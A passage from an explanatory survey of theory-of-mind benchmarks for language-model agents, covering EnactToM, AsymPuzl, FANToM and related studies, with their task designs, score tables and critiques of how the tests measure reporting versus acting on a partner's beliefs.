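Juneja and colleagues set the depth more directly, by writing it into the goal. Their benchmark EnactToM, released in May 2026, has 300 household tasks: 112 with a depth of one, 79 with a depth of two and 109 with a depth of three. They stopped at three because they consider deeper reasoning difficult even for people. Almost all the tasks are for two or three agents. In half the tasks the agents have only a shared goal, and in the other half they also have private ones. Juneja and colleagues use K more loosely than Halpern and Moses do, and count an agent as knowing a fact once it has seen the fact or received it in a message.

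Every task has closed rooms and a limit on messages, and 48 have remote controls. In 172 tasks, some agents cannot write to each other directly. A few tasks have odder devices, such as a handle that works backwards. The agents all read the same vague description, such as an instruction to get the house ready for an inspection. The details are in their secrets, which are private notes about where an agent may go, which objects matter and how the devices work.

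A language-model agent writes the tasks. It loads a simulated house and receives a target depth. It first writes the goal in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. The goal combines physical conditions with K-statements. The agent then bases the description and the secrets on the goal. An ordinary program checks that every object in the goal exists and that the K-statements have the right depth.

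Another check establishes that the task has a solution. In an example from Juneja and colleagues, agent 1 is in a room with a bowl and a table, and can send two messages to agent 0. The goal is that the bowl is on the table, a cabinet is open, and agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows that the bowl is on the table. Standard planning programs cannot handle K, so the software turns each piece of knowledge into a condition that is either met or not. "Agent 1 knows" is met when the bowl is on the table and agent 1 is there to see it. "Agent 0 knows" takes one message from agent 1, and "agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows" takes another. The planner then finds a solution in which agent 1 places the bowl, sees it there and sends both messages, while another agent opens the cabinet. A person would hardly need the second message, since an honest report from agent 1 about the bowl already shows that agent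 1 knows where it is.

Two language models, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.2, then judge the task on eight criteria, such as whether every agent is necessary, and both must approve it. Juneja and colleagues found that one judge was not enough, because GPT-5.2 rarely objected when the secrets gave away the strategy and Kimi-K2.5 tended to accept devices that played no real part in the task. When they relaxed the criterion against giving away the strategy, some secrets told agents whom to ask and what to pass on, and the average pass rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%.

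Finally, a team of agents attempts the task with all secrets shared, and the result is that team's full-information baseline. If the team fails, the software rejects the task, because something other than missing information must be making it difficult, such as finding or moving the objects. Without this trial, 51% of the generated tasks could not be solved even with full information. In the real test, the secrets are private again, and the agents get twice as many turns and messages as in the trial.

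### The hidden cabinet

One of the tasks with a depth of three asks three agents to put a picture frame on a particular kitchen cabinet, among other jobs. Agent 0 knows the target is cabinet 43 but may not enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knows the frame is on a stool in the closet but may not enter the closet. Agent 2 can enter both rooms but knows neither fact. The task allows one message per agent and limits who can write to whom.

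Like Ana, agent 0 has a fact that it cannot use itself, and it can work out that a partner needs it. It should name the cabinet immediately, so that agent 2 can fetch the frame and put it in the right place. In the run that Juneja and colleagues describe, agent 0 instead spent 15 turns on other jobs. On turn 5, agent 1 told agent 2 where to find the frame and guessed that it belonged on cabinet 40. Agent 2 put the frame there on turn 10. Agent 0 named the right cabinet on turn 16, when the episode was almost over.

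To avoid this, Agent 0 needed to recognise that its partners did not know the cabinet, and that they would not wait for it to tell them and would probably guess. The K-operator can express the first point, but the second is a prediction about behaviour.

### What the score depends on

Juneja and colleagues say that a task requires a given depth when success depends on K-statements nested to that depth. However, they count a task as solved when all its physical conditions are met. They use the K-statements only to generate questions, which the agents answer after the episode and which are scored separately. Models often did well on these questions but badly on the tasks.

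In the bowl example, the physical conditions are that the bowl is on the table and the cabinet is open. The example allows agent 1 to place the bowl and another agent to open the cabinet without communicating. They would then have solved a task with a depth of two without knowing anything about each other.

The task-writing agent and the judges have instructions meant to prevent this. The agent must check that nobody could meet the physical conditions without communicating, and the judges must check that the goal is still worthwhile without its K-statements. The hidden cabinet meets both requirements, since agent 2 would have to guess the right cabinet unless somebody told it. But agent 2 only needs to know where the frame is and where it should go. These are facts about the house, with a depth of one, although the task is labelled as depth three.

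Juneja and colleagues also checked 50 tasks by hand, looking at whether the outermost agent in each K-statement could see the fact for itself, and concluded that 49 had the intended depth. This confirms that the K-statements are not trivial, but not that a team needs such knowledge to succeed, because the K-statements do not affect success.

Other puzzles do make success depend on depth. Halpern and Moses discuss a famous one about children with muddy foreheads, which also works with Ana and Ben. Both are muddy, and each can see only the other's forehead. Someone repeatedly asks them both whether they can prove that their own forehead is muddy, and they answer at the same time. Each already knows that at least one of them is muddy. But Ana does not know that Ben knows this, because if her forehead were clean he would see no mud at all. Suppose that, before the first question, someone tells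 them both that at least one of them is muddy. They both answer "no" to the first question. Ana then realises that Ben must have seen mud on her, since otherwise he would have said "yes". Ben reasons likewise, and both answer "yes" to the second question.

Without the announcement they would answer "no" forever, and telling each of them privately would not help, because each also needs to know what the other knows. The announcement gives them that knowledge, though it adds nothing new about the mud. Like Maxi's story, however, the puzzle is well known, so a model may simply remember the answer.

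### Telling everything

Reporting everything, which doesn't require modeling the partner, could also work well in EnactToM, because a team has completed every accepted task with all the secrets revealed. If the agents share all their secrets on the first turn, they are in almost the same position as that team. Juneja and colleagues limit the number of messages but mention no limit on their length, so a single message could contain all of an agent's secrets. In the hidden cabinet task, agents 0 and 1 could each send theirs to agent 2.

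This is harder when some agents cannot write to each other. Of the 49 tasks that passed the check by hand, 16 needed only one direct message to satisfy the K-statement, while in the other 33 the information had to go through an intermediary. An agent could deal with this by also passing on everything it receives, as long as it has enough messages. But if three agents are in a row, each can write only to its neighbours, and the middle one has a single message left, it must decide which neighbour needs the information more, and a policy of sending everything doesn't help it decide.

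The best strategy in AsymPuzl, a puzzle of coloured shapes that Cadet and colleagues introduced in December 2025, is for each agent to tell its partner everything it knows. GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 did this and solved every puzzle, even with 20 pieces. They did not have to work out what their partner was missing, because the prompt included this information. For example, the agent called Bob reads in his instructions that his partner knows the order of the shapes but not the colours.

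Cadet and colleagues found in their first attempts that some agents were not sharing information. They suspected that these agents thought their partner could see their actions as well as their messages, so they added another hint to the prompt, explaining that the partner could not see their actions. This was sensible if they wanted the agents to communicate, but it also corrected the kind of mistake that a test of theory of mind might look for.

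The weaker models' failures are more informative, because these models could evidently do the puzzle itself but had difficulty working with a partner. Cadet and colleagues measured a solo baseline, the score of one agent given all the information and all the actions. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o both solved every five-piece puzzle alone, but in pairs without feedback, GPT-3.5-turbo solved none and GPT-4o solved fewer than half. In one game, GPT-4o's Alice asked Bob to confirm that her answer was right, as if he could see it.

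More information about the partner did not always help. Pairs of Claude 3.5 agents solved 83.3% of the puzzles when each learned whether its own answer and its partner's were correct. They solved only 36.7% when the feedback also listed the wrong positions in each answer. Cadet and colleagues suggest that the extra detail overloaded the agents and lacked context, because Alice learns where Bob's mistakes are but cannot see his answer.

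### When a message budget closes the shortcut

Cadet and colleagues left limits on communication for future work. A budget on the number or length of messages would not make AsymPuzl a better test of what Alice thinks Bob needs, because Bob needs the complete order of the shapes, and that is all Alice knows. If the budget is large enough for Bob to be certain of the solution, it is large enough for Alice to tell him everything she knows.

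A budget is useful only if an agent knows more than it can send, its partner needs less than that, and what the partner needs changes from game to game. The earlier version of the door puzzle, where a number on Ben's wall determines which of the ten colours on Ana's wall opens her door, meets all three conditions. Suppose her one message can name *b* colours, and she always sends the first *b* on her list. The colour Ben needs is among them with probability *b*/10, and otherwise he guesses among three buttons, so his chance of pressing the right one is *b*/10 + (1 − *b*/10)/3.

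| Colours Ana can send | Ana always sends the first ones | Ana knows which one Ben needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% |
| 5 | 67% | 100% |
| 9 | 93% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

Knowing what Ben needs makes a great difference if Ana has room for only one of the ten colours, but if she has room for nine, an experimenter would have to run many games to notice the difference. If the budget limits only the number of messages, Ana can put all ten colours in one message, and knowing what Ben needs no longer makes a difference.

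A limit on length avoids this. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), two agents with different private information choose which facts to send within a budget of 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write). The software withholds any message that is too long, so an agent that tries to send everything may send nothing. The experiment also tests a fixed procedure that sends facts in a set order within the budget, like an Ana who always starts at the top of her list. An agent shows that it can choose well only to the extent that it beats this procedure.

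In one task, the information is a table and the question is about one row. When both agents can see the question, even the fixed procedure sends the right row. The same would be true in the door puzzle if Ben could first write "I need colour number seven". Ana would only have to answer him, and Ben would be the one who had realised that she could not see his number. To test whether Ana can work out what he needs herself, a designer would have to stop Ben from asking and give her another clue, such as a camera showing his wall.

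## Reporting a partner's beliefs and acting on them

An experimenter can test whether Ana understands Ben's situation by asking her whether he knows which colour opens her door, or by saying nothing and seeing whether she sends him the colour. Asking her tests literal theory of mind, the ability to correctly answer questions about what another agent knows, believes or will do. Watching her play tests functional theory of mind, the ability to choose actions that fit what the other agent knows, believes or will do without being prompted. Ana passes the literal test but fails the functional one if she answers that Ben cannot see her wall and then writes "press the button" without naming the colour.

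Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) introduced both terms in *Position*, where they argue that most theory-of-mind tests for language models are "broken" because they measure only the literal kind.

### Prediction and regret

Riemer and colleagues measure literal theory of mind by having a model predict each of its partner's moves and counting how many predictions are right. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, the reward an agent misses by not responding to its partner in the best possible way. Over *n* rounds,

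regret = (b₁ − r₁) + (b₂ − r₂) + … + (bₙ − rₙ)

where r is the reward the agent received in a round and b is the reward that the best policy against the same partner would have received.

Their main example is rock, paper, scissors, with 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the opponent always plays rock, the best policy is to play paper, which earns 1 point per round. An agent that picks its moves at random earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 per round, even if it correctly predicts "rock" every time.

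Several language models predicted their opponents' moves well but made poor use of the predictions. Riemer and colleagues had eight models, six of them versions of Llama 2, play 100 rounds against opponents that never changed their move. The models predicted between 92% and 97% of the moves correctly. A player that chose the winning reply to each predicted move would have had a regret of at most 0.12 per round. The models' actual regret was between 0.54 and 1.02, while a simple program that learned from the results of earlier rounds had a regret of 0.08. Playing at random is a sensible defence against a clever opponent, but not against one that plays rock every round.

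### The argument against asking questions

The argument that Riemer and colleagues build on this has five premises:

1. Most theory-of-mind tests for language models ask questions about other people, because researchers modelled them on tests for humans.
2. The answers reveal how an agent will treat a partner only if the agent uses the same understanding when it acts.
3. With people, we can take this consistency for granted.
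4. With language models we cannot. They can give convincing explanations that have little to do with how they reached an answer, and in rock, paper, scissors their predictions had little effect on their moves.
5. When we let a program act for us, we care about how it acts.

They conclude that tests for agents should measure how well an agent adapts its actions to a partner.

The third premise is too strong. Juneja and colleagues note that adults with full access to a partner's perspective still fall back on their own when their minds are busy. The argument can allow for this, because it requires only that language models be inconsistent enough that their answers are a poor guide to their actions. Riemer and colleagues also accept an exception to the fifth premise, since a good prediction may be all we want from a program if a person will make the decision.

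A model can also play well without predicting its opponent's moves well. A small version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, had a regret of 0.07 against opponents that always made the same move. Yet it predicted only 64% of their moves correctly, and a player that followed its predictions would have had a regret of 0.54. Against opponents whose moves depended on its own, the model's regret was much higher, at 0.91.

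### Other causes of a bad move

The best reply to Riemer and colleagues is that an agent's action can fail for reasons unrelated to its understanding of its partner. Ana may understand that Ben needs her colour, but misread her wall, write a message in a format that the harness rejects, or forget that she has already used her only press. All these mistakes increase regret, so a poor functional score does not show that an agent misunderstands its partner.

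One of Riemer and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. They told Llama 3 70B what its opponent was about to do, so it had nothing to predict. The model's regret in rock, paper, scissors was still 0.24 per round, and 0.15 when the prompt also stressed maximising its reward. It did worse in the Battle of the Sexes, a repeated cooperative game in which two players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. Its regret there was 1.34, against 0.21 for the simple learning program, which wasn't told its opponent's next move. Removing the table of rewards or the record of earlier rounds from the prompt sometimes improved the model's play, and Riemer and colleagues concluded that it had trouble reasoning over long prompts. That trouble could affect it even in a game with no other player.

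This reply does not justify using question tests alone, because they don't measure whether an agent uses what it understands. But action tests measure other abilities along with theory of mind, so to interpret a failed action, an experimenter also needs to know how the agent acts when someone tells it the relevant beliefs.

### How well models answer questions

Recent models do very well on the simplest questions. An experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a false-belief story similar to Maxi's and asked models how likely the character was to look in each container. GPT-5 gave about 100% to the container where the character believed the object was and 0% to the one where it really was. Knowing the true location did not bias its answers. The older GPT-4o gave the correct container only 43% when the model did not know the true location,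 and about 77% when it did.

FANToM, a benchmark from 2023, is more demanding. It consists of small talk among several people, some of whom leave, miss something and come back. A model reads the whole conversation and answers several questions about the missed fact: what a given person believes about it, who could answer a question about it, and who has access to it. The strictest score gives credit for a scenario only if the model answers all these questions correctly, because a reader who kept track of what each person knew should be able to do so.

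In 2023, GPT-4 scored 12.3% on this measure, the highest of any model, while graduate students scored 87.5%. In a 2026 rerun on 174 of the 870 question sets, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. The rerun used a language model to mark the answers, while the original used simpler text comparisons, so some of the improvement may be due to the change in marking.

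The models were better at choosing between two possible beliefs than at listing everyone who knew a fact. In one conversation, Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that a man knew a story told before he arrived. In another, GPT-5.5 left out a listener who had clearly heard a remark but had not explicitly confirmed it. Some answers marked wrong are defensible. In one scenario, a character greets a newcomer by the name of a woman who has left. The model inferred that he had confused the two and therefore expected the newcomer to know what the woman who had left had heard.

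Scores on FANToM can vary greatly with the test's format. *Jev-ToM* (2026) required exact matches, and GPT-5.6 Luna got 24.2% of 227 belief questions right, compared with 35.2% for GPT-3.5. Yet GPT-5.6 Luna answered 97.7% of the control questions correctly. A model this new is unlikely to understand beliefs less well than one from 2023, so the format of the questions or the marking probably explains much of the difference.

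### From a belief to a prediction

Even when a model only answers questions, it can be better at reporting a character's beliefs than at using them. *SimpleToM* (2024) consists of short stories in which a character is unaware of something, such as a hidden defect in a product at a grocery shop. A model has to say whether the character is aware of it, what the character will do next, and whether the character's behaviour is reasonable. The best models of the time were generally good at the awareness question and worse at the other two.

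In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) used these stories to test three small models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the questions about awareness correctly but only 28.9% of those about behaviour. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. This suggests that the model often predicted what someone who knew all the facts would do, even though it had just said that the character didn't know one of them.

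When Saxena and colleagues added a reminder of the character's mental state to the prompt, the model's score on behaviour rose to 63.2%, so some of its errors came from not using a belief it could report. Many errors remained, however. On another benchmark, where beliefs and feelings change from scene to scene, the best of the three models scored only 42.2% even with a table of the correct mental states. Saxena and colleagues leave open whether the models lack a necessary reasoning ability or have it but fail to use it. They tested no model larger than 20 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to the leading models.

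### The same goals in both forms

A model may do better on one test than another because the material is easier. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, avoided this problem by giving models the same goals in two forms. One goal might be that Liam believes Ava is in the break room when she is somewhere else. In the question form, the model reads a story in which this happens and answers questions about where Ava is and where Liam thinks she is. In the action form, the model has to create this situation by moving people and objects. It could let Liam see Ava enter the break room, send him away and then move her.

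The percentages below follow from their counts for the 440 tasks with a false belief. A model passed the question form only if it answered every question about the task correctly.

| Model | Passed by answering | Passed by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7 | 47.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9 | 36.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1 | 33.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0 | 0.2 |
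| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.3 | 0.0 |

Three models that answered about as well as GPT-5 were much worse at acting, as Riemer and colleagues would expect. GPT-5 did equally well at both, and was the only model to outperform the human participants. But its answers did not predict its actions well. It achieved 82% of the goals for which it had answered all the questions correctly, and 73% of the others.

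Because these characters follow the model's instructions exactly, the model has to work out what they will see and believe, but not what they will decide to do. But Ben might press a button before Ana has finished writing to him.

### EnactToM's scores

The household benchmark EnactToM includes partners that make their own decisions. A team's task score depends only on the physical conditions, and a separate score comes from questions the agents answer afterwards, such as what agent 2 would report about cabinet 31.

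Juneja and colleagues ran every task three times with each model and used three measures of success:

- Average is the percentage of all runs that succeeded.
- Pass@3 is the percentage of tasks with at least one success in three runs.
- Pass^3 is the percentage of tasks with three successes in three runs.

Suppose a team solves one task in all three runs and another in only one. It succeeds in four runs out of six, so its average is 67%. Its Pass@3 is 100% and its Pass^3 is 50%. Juneja and colleagues emphasise Pass^3, because a team that succeeds once in three attempts may have been lucky.

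The results for the standard split, the easier half of the benchmark, were as follows. Asterisks mark models with missing runs, which count as failures.

| Standard split | Tasks: average | Pass@3 | Pass^3 | Questions: average | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 70.0 | 22.5 | 27.5 | 52.5 | 12.5 |
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 62.5 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 47.5 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 32.5 | 5.0 | 17.5 | 35.0 | 0.0 |
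| O3 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 0.0 | 34.2 | 55.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini* | 10.8 | 22.5 | 0.0 | 21.7 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5* | 5.8 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2* | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On the hard split, the models solved far fewer tasks but answered more of the questions correctly.

| Hard split | Tasks: average | Pass@3 | Pass^3 | Questions: average | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
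|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Flash | 4.2 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 42.5 | 72.5 | 12.5 |
| Gemini-Pro | 6.7 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 63.3 | 87.5 | 37.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 44.2 | 77.5 | 15.0 |
| O3 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 52.5 | 87.5 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini* | 3.3 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 31.7 | 62.5 | 2.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5* | 5.8 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 44.2 | 70.0 | 17.5 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2* | 8.3 | 22.5 | 0.0 | 36.7 | 65.0 | 5.0 |

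Juneja and colleagues say each split has 150 tasks, but these percentages cannot come from 150 tasks, because 12.5% of 150 is 18.75. The percentages and the published margins of error all fit 40 tasks per split, or 120 runs per model. The scores by task type fit 22 tasks with only a shared goal and 18 that also have private goals. With 40 tasks, passing one more or one fewer changes a Pass@3 or Pass^3 score by 2.5 points.

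No model solved any hard task in all three runs, which is to be expected with such low averages. Gemini-Pro succeeded in eight of its 120 runs, each time on a different task. If it had the same 6.7% chance in every run, it would solve a given task in all three runs about once in 3,300 tries, and there were only 40 tasks. The result does rule out the possibility that some model could reliably solve a small group of the hard tasks.

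### Why the gap depends on the split

Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often say what their partners know but cannot reliably use that knowledge to coordinate. Results on the hard split fit this conclusion, with the seven models averaging 5.2% on the tasks and 45.0% on the questions. On the standard split, they averaged 18.7% and 19.1%, almost no gap. Both Gemini models did better on the tasks than on the questions, GPT-5.4 did equally well on both, and O3 did much better on the questions. The results also depend on the sample of tasks. In another published set of results for the benchmark, with ten models, every model did better on the questions in both splits.

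The way Juneja and colleagues produced the tasks could create part of the gap. The language model that writes new tasks is given existing ones as examples. In the standard split, 80% of these examples were tasks that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed, compared with 90% in the hard split. The software also normally accepts a new task only if the model used to check it fails when information is private and succeeds when it has all the information.

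Such selection can create a gap without any change in a team's abilities. For example, a team might always solve 50 of 100 tasks, never solve the other 50, and answer half of the belief questions correctly in each group. It would score 50% on both tasks and questions. If a designer kept only the tasks that the team failed, the team would score 0% on tasks and still 50% on questions. Keeping only the tasks with wrongly answered questions would produce the opposite gap.

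Selecting failed tasks is a reasonable way to make a benchmark harder, but it makes the size of the gap a poor measure of the difference between the two abilities. This selection also does not easily explain why question scores rose from the standard split to the hard one. Gemini-Pro's average rose from 27.5% to 63.3%, and DeepSeek-v3.2's rose from 0% to 36.7%. The two splits contain different questions, and those on the hard split may have been easier. Missing runs may also have contributed to DeepSeek-v3.2's increase.

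An agent can also answer these questions correctly without having had the knowledge when it needed it. In the hidden cabinet task, agent 2 learned the right cabinet on turn 16, after it had put the frame on the wrong one, so it could correctly answer a later question about where the frame belonged. Sometimes an agent may not need to follow events at all. In the task-writing instructions, one example of an acceptable secret is that by the end the agent must be confident that a teammate knows stand 34 is open. If asked what the teammate would say about stand 34, the agent could guess "open" from the secret alone.

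It would be fairer to ask Ana, just before she writes to Ben, what he knows. But the question might remind her to tell him the colour, much as Saxena's reminders improved Llama's predictions. An experimenter could avoid this by stopping some runs to ask the question and letting others continue without it.

### What went wrong in the failed runs

Juneja and colleagues read 40 failed runs and attributed 37 of them (93%) to problems with what agents knew or told each other. They describe five kinds of failure but give counts for only three.

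| Kind of failure | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a fact that a partner needs | 7 | An agent names the right cabinet after its partner has used the wrong one |
| Not making sure that a teammate knows something | 8 | An agent opens a fridge and tells nobody |
| Wasting scarce messages | 4 | An agent that knows the right table tries to write to a teammate it cannot reach, sends a less important fact to the one it can, then tries the first teammate again |
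| Ignoring a partner's limits | not given | An agent twice asks a partner to put a bowl in a kitchen that the partner may not enter |
| Sabotaging the shared goal or revealing a private one | not given | An agent announces that it will close a fridge that the team needs open, and closes it |

The three counts add up to 19, so if each run belongs to one category, the other two categories must account for 18 of the 37 runs. Juneja and colleagues call the procedure a manual audit and mention neither written criteria nor a second reader. Even if every judgement was right, a random sample of 40 leaves considerable uncertainty, with a 95% confidence interval from about 80% to 97%.

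Some of the examples also have other explanations. An agent's silence about the open fridge can't have made the team fail, since success depends only on the physical conditions and the fridge was open. A missing bottle is a more likely reason. In its last message, the same agent wrote that the team still needed to find one, and two turns later all the agents declared that they were done. The agent that closed the other fridge had a private goal to do so, and may have understood its teammates well.

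The agent that asked its partner to enter a forbidden kitchen is a clearer case. Juneja and colleagues report that the agent had access to its partner's restriction, but made the request twice and stopped only when the partner objected. The case of the unreachable teammate is similar. After the first failed attempt, the software showed the agent which partner it could write to, but the agent never sent that partner the name of the table.

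### One decision at a time

Reasoning models do much better when they have to make only one decision. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) used a text game to test 28 models released since May 2024. Each model plays with a teammate, B, against one or two opponents. It reads a story in which players put objects into containers, move them, and leave or enter the room. It then learns which player will have to say what is in a particular container. A correct answer earns that player's team one point.

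Before the answer, the model may tell another player what a container holds, ask another player, or pass. Telling or asking loses half a point and passing has no penalty, which removes the advantage of always telling a partner everything. If B left the room before somebody replaced the apple in the bag with a ball, the model should tell B about the ball. If nobody touched the bag after B left, B already has the right answer and the model should pass.

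The game has four parts:

- The model must ask for help if the contents may have changed while it was outside.
- It must notice whether B saw the latest change.
- It must work out whether B's belief is still correct, even if B was outside at the end.
- It must help its teammate but not its opponents.

In each part, always choosing the same one of the two plausible actions would score 50%. Ten human participants did well on all four.

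The best reasoning models were nearly perfect on all four parts. Models that had to act immediately, without writing out any reasoning, did much worse. Among these, the models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any part. The newest matched the human participants at judging what others knew, but none did notably better than chance at recognising its own ignorance. In one story, somebody puts an apple in a box, and the model then leaves the room while the others stay. Without reasoning, GPT-5 chose to pass, as if it still knew what the box contained. With reasoning, it recognised that the others might have moved the apple, and it asked B.

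Ackerman also investigated why models without reasoning failed by testing some of those that had done fairly well. When they had to decide whether to correct B's belief, they chose the right action 64% of the time. When asked what B believed in the stories where B was wrong, they answered correctly 99.7% of the time. When he replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, they chose the right action 97% of the time.

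These models could report B's belief, and they could act correctly when given a list of the beliefs. They often failed only when they had to work out the beliefs and choose an action in one step. This is good evidence of the gap that Riemer and colleagues describe, because the models' success with the list shows that they understood the rules and the scoring. Reasoning seems to close the gap by letting a model write such a list for itself. The models' trouble with their own ignorance was different, because they could not reliably report it either. When asked whether they knew for certain what was in the container, they were right only 62% of the time.

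The list did not help every model. On the same decision about B's belief, the seven weakest models that Ackerman could still test scored 43% without the list and 50% with it, which is no better than chance. They evidently had trouble turning a known belief into a good action, as the reply to Riemer and colleagues would predict. The same failure can therefore have different causes in different models.

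Reasoning was not enough in EnactToM, where teams of o3, a reasoning model, solved 12.5% of the standard tasks and 5.0% of the hard ones. The tasks are much longer, averaging about 19 turns, and the agents have to find objects and manage their messages as well as keep track of one another. Small error rates compound over so many turns. An agent that makes the right decision 95% of the time has a 36% chance of making 20 right decisions in a row.

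Ackerman's game also gives the model a complete story before it acts, and B does nothing until the model decides. In the hidden cabinet task, the other agents kept working while agent 0 had not yet sent its message.

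## Predicting what a partner will do next

An agent anticipates its partner when it acts on what it expects the partner to do, before the partner does it. It reacts when it adjusts to something the partner has done or is already doing. In the door puzzle, suppose Ana is five steps from her door and Ben presses the right button on turn 10. If Ana expects this and sets off on turn 5, she reaches the door just as it unlocks. If she waits until she hears the lock click, she gets there on turn 15. She goes free in both cases, and the team scores the same.

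Rewarding speed would favour Ana anticipating Ben's actions, but it would also favour her always standing by the door without thinking about him, or Ben pressing five turns sooner. A better team score is therefore poor evidence that either of them anticipated the other.

An experimenter can learn more by varying what Ben is about to do. In some runs, the harness could block Ana's message about her colour and tell her it was blocked. Ben then has a good reason to save his only press, so Ana should stay where she is and write again if she anticipates him, but will still walk to the door if she does so out of habit. The door could also lock again three turns after the click, so that an agent that waits for the click before moving arrives too late.

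Many existing tests can't distinguish agents that anticipate their partners from agents that only react. *Probing Dec-pomdp Reasoning In Cooperative MARL* reports that in over half the cooperative scenarios it examines, trained agents that react only to what they currently observe do as well as agents with memory.

### A shared home with three switches

In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) separated reaction from anticipation more carefully. Two language-model agents, one playing a robot and the other a human, do chores in a simulated home, such as moving plates from the dining table to the kitchen. They know the rooms and furniture but have to find the objects. Both can walk around and move things, but only the agent playing the human can clean, fill, pour, or switch appliances on and off. They cannot send each other messages or share plans.

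An agent chooses an action such as picking up a cup, the simulator carries it out over many small steps, and the agent then chooses again. The two rarely choose at the same moment, so each usually makes its decision while the other is in the middle of something. Szlatincsán and colleagues could switch three features on or off:

- **Seeing the partner.** While the agents are in the same room, each reads a short description of what the other is visibly doing, such as walking in the hallway or picking up an apple. It also learns about any objects the partner can currently see.
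- **Sharing object knowledge.** While the agents are in the same room, the software gives both of them up-to-date information about every object that either has found. It does not say which of them found or moved an object.
- **Predicting the partner.** Before choosing its own action, each agent must name the action it expects its partner to choose next.

They tested all eight combinations with four models on the same 1,000 tasks. Both agents in a pair ran the same model, so an agent could sometimes predict its partner by working out what it would do itself. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed and the average number of simulator steps.

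| Model | Features switched on | Success without prediction | Success with prediction | Steps without prediction | Steps with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Neither | 60.9 | 55.0 | 4,214 | 4,243 |
| | Sharing | 54.3 | 56.2 | 4,914 | 4,121 |
| | Seeing | 58.8 | 56.6 | 4,022 | 4,017 |
| | Both | 62.3 | 57.2 | 3,781 | 3,890 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Neither | 76.0 | 72.9 | 3,056 | 3,648 |
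| | Sharing | 76.9 | 72.1 | 3,041 | 3,125 |
| | Seeing | 76.2 | 72.5 | 3,425 | 3,019 |
| | Both | 77.5 | 72.8 | 3,095 | 2,849 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Neither | 80.4 | 76.0 | 4,118 | 4,304 |
| | Sharing | 79.9 | 75.8 | 3,081 | 3,416 |
| | Seeing | 81.2 | 79.1 | 3,193 | 3,453 |
| | Both | 81.1 | 78.6 | 2,911 | 3,107 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Neither | 82.3 | 75.2 | 3,857 | 5,486 |
| | Sharing | 82.2 | 75.6 | 2,951 | 4,249 |
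| | Seeing | 83.6 | 78.4 | 3,112 | 3,927 |
| | Both | 82.4 | 80.0 | 2,794 | 3,551 |

Sharing object knowledge alone cut the number of steps by 25% for Gemini and 23% for DeepSeek, with almost no change in success. It made little difference to the larger Llama model, but the smaller one took 17% more steps and completed fewer tasks. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the small model could not infer why new objects had appeared in its records, so it went after objects that its partner was already handling.

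When agents could see their partner, the share of unnecessary rearrangements fell for all four models, for example from 38.2% to 28.1% for DeepSeek. An agent that sees its partner pick up the apple can react by leaving it alone, without predicting what the partner will do next.

The division of labour hardly changed. The robot completed between 52% and 61% of the subtasks in every run, and it usually finished first. The human then carried on alone, probably because some of its jobs have to come last. For instance, somebody has to move a lamp before the human can switch it on in its new place. The human worked alone for less time when the agents could see each other and share object knowledge.

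Requiring predictions lowered the success rate in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by up to 7.1 percentage points, and by an average of 3.9 points across all 16. The exception was the small Llama model with only shared object knowledge, where success rose by 1.9 points. Szlatincsán and colleagues ran each combination only once, so a difference of two points may be due to chance. But if prediction had no effect and the comparisons were independent, a result this lopsided would occur only about once in 2,000 tries. The comparisons share tasks and models, so they are not fully independent, but chance still seems an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern.

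### Strict and lenient scoring

Suppose the human is carrying a cup to a table and will put it down there. The robot predicts that the human will walk to the table. Lenient scoring accepts this prediction because it allows either the partner's current action or the next one. Strict scoring accepts only the next action, putting down the cup. An agent can therefore do well under lenient scoring by describing what its partner is already doing.

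The table shows how often the robot correctly named the type of action, such as walking or placing, ignoring the object and the destination.

| Model | Lenient, neither feature | Lenient, seeing and sharing | Strict, neither feature | Strict, seeing and sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.8 | 37.9 | 23.1 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.5 | 55.5 | 27.5 | 35.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 38.0 | 52.4 | 23.1 | 30.3 |
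| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.9 | 49.0 | 18.7 | 31.5 |

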